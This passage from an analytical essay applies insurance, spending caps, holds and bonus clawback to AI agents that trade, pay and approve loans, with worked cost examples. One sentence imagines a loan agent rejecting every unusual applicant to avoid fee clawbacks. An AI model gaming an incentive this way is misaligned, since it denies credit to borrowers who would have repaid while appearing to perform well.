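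The 61 percent figure leaves out the premiums that users paid, so users didn't save 61 percent. With a fair premium and no collateral, insured users would pay on average what they would otherwise have lost. Insurance makes their costs predictable, and collateral shifts part of those costs to the agent.

In this model, a fair premium gives the underwriter an expected profit of zero. The underwriter ended a single run at that premium $1,412 in debt, which Hua and colleagues take as proof that it has to charge more. But that debt came from bad luck, and another run could have ended in profit. An underwriter does still need a margin to cover its expenses and bad luck.

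The result was more worrying when the underwriter missed every sign of risk. It offered cover for free, 82 percent of users took it, and their losses fell by up to 91 percent. The underwriter lost $67,483 but could keep paying claims because the simulation allowed it to spend money it didn't have. Outside the simulation, users would have found that their cover was worthless.

The simulation also reveals every failure as soon as the job ends. This is realistic for a currency exchange, but a tax return with a hidden mistake may look successful for two years. Before insuring such work, an underwriter needs to know how long failures take to surface as well as how often they occur.

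### Why waiting doesn't suit trades

A two-day challenge window changes a share trade itself, because the share's price will move in that time, whereas the billing module stays the same while the buyer tests it.

If an agent buys $10,000 worth of shares whose price typically moves by 2 percent a day, and its user can cancel the purchase a day later, the user gains about $80 on average by cancelling whenever the price has fallen and buying again at the lower price. The seller would have to charge for that right. Allowing cancellation only for real errors would reduce the problem, but users would look hardest for errors after the price had fallen. The same right for half an hour of trading would be worth about $22, which helps explain why exchanges keep their cancellation windows short and ignore later price moves.

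Holding the order for a day before it reaches the market avoids this problem, but the trade then goes through at the next day's price and may no longer make sense, which makes the delay unworkable for someone who wants to sell during a crash.

A seller can sometimes take on the risk that the price changes while a buyer checks an agent's purchase. When customers book directly with an airline at least seven days before departure, US airlines must either hold the fare for 24 hours or let them cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. That gives a passenger a day to notice that an AI agent booked a one-hour connection, without losing the fare. Airlines can afford this because they can usually sell the seat again.

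For most trades, a spending limit works better than a delay. Suppose a company's investment agent has access to $50,000 and normally places orders of $10,000. One order in 500 loses all the money the agent can access, for example because the agent trades on a fake exchange. Orders gain $60 on average if placed immediately and nothing if placed a day later.

A reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad orders during a one-day hold. A cap limits the agent to spending $10,000 a day without a person's approval. The company can also insure against losses above $1,000 for a premium of 1.5 times the expected claims.

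| Cost per order | No protection | One-day hold | Cap | Cap and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss the company bears | $100 | $20 | $20 | $2 |
| Gain lost by waiting | $0 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurance premium | $0 | $0 | $0 | $27 |
| Total | $100 | $80 | $20 | $29 |

The cap provides most of the protection. Insurance adds $9 to the average cost, which is worth paying if the company would struggle to survive a $10,000 loss. The hold would be cheaper than the cap with insurance only if a day's delay cost less than $9, not counting the reviewer's time.

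Some payments can wait a day at no cost. If the agent is paying a $10,000 invoice that isn't due until next week, the company should use both the hold and the cap, which together cut the expected loss from $100 to $4.

The cap, like a limit on early payment, has to cover all of the agent's transactions together. Card networks already offer a similar limit. In an example from Visa's *Security and Trust*, a user tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100, and the network checks that limit in real time. If the agent buys the wrong shoes, the user loses at most $100.

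A company can also delay only suspicious payments. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Goodwin recommends asking the user to confirm unusual amounts or merchants, so that ordinary purchases aren't delayed.

### Bonuses that banks can take back

Caps and quick reviews don't help with decisions that look fine for years. An agent that approves business loans may seem excellent until its borrowers start to default. The closest human precedent is bankers' pay. Regulators let the loan stand but make the bank hold back part of the banker's bonus (deferral) or allow the bank to take the bonus back later (clawback).

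| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| EU deferral | At least 40% of the bonus for four years, or five for senior managers at large banks |
| British deferral | Up to four years since October 2025, when regulators shortened a limit of seven years for senior managers |
| British clawback | Seven years from the award, and up to ten for senior managers under investigation |
| US clawback at listed companies | Bonuses from the three years before the company has to correct its accounts |

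The US rule applies to executives at all listed companies, even those who weren't at fault, but they repay only the part of their bonus that was based on the wrong figures. A loan that goes bad doesn't trigger the rule unless the accounts were also wrong.

Some evidence suggests that such rules reduce risk-taking. In a Bank of England experiment from 2018, Qun Harris and colleagues found that volunteers took fewer risks when they could lose their bonuses, but the effect was weaker when the bonus depended on reaching a high target. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that British banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial crisis after the pay rules took effect, but more of their chief executives left. Banks also had to hold more capital in those years, so the pay rules may not fully explain the drop in risk.

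People also adapt to what a clawback covers. Lilian Chan and colleagues studied US companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks. Managers became less likely to raise reported profits through accounting choices and more likely to do so by cutting spending, for example on research. Such cuts don't trigger a clawback. Similarly, an AI operator that lost its fee only when a borrower defaulted could have its agent reject every unusual applicant, including many who would have repaid.

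A bank could withhold part of the fee it pays the operator of a loan agent. Suppose the agent approves 1,000 loans for a fee of $100 each, and the bank withholds $40 of each fee for four years. The default rate is 3 percent with careful checks and 5 percent with careless ones, but careless checks save the operator $15 per loan. The operator loses all the withheld fees if more than 40 borrowers default within the four years.

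If the defaults are independent, a careful operator loses the $40,000 about 3 percent of the time and a careless one about 92 percent of the time. Being careless therefore saves an operator $15,000 but loses it about $35,000 more on average, ignoring any preference for money now over money later. Waiting four years for the $40,000 costs the operator $12,800 in simple interest at 8 percent, which it will probably add to its price.

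In a recession, even a careful operator could have more than 40 defaults. The contract should therefore require the agent's loans to be compared with similar loans that other lenders made in the same months, so that the operator pays for the agent's bad decisions while the bank bears the risk of a downturn.
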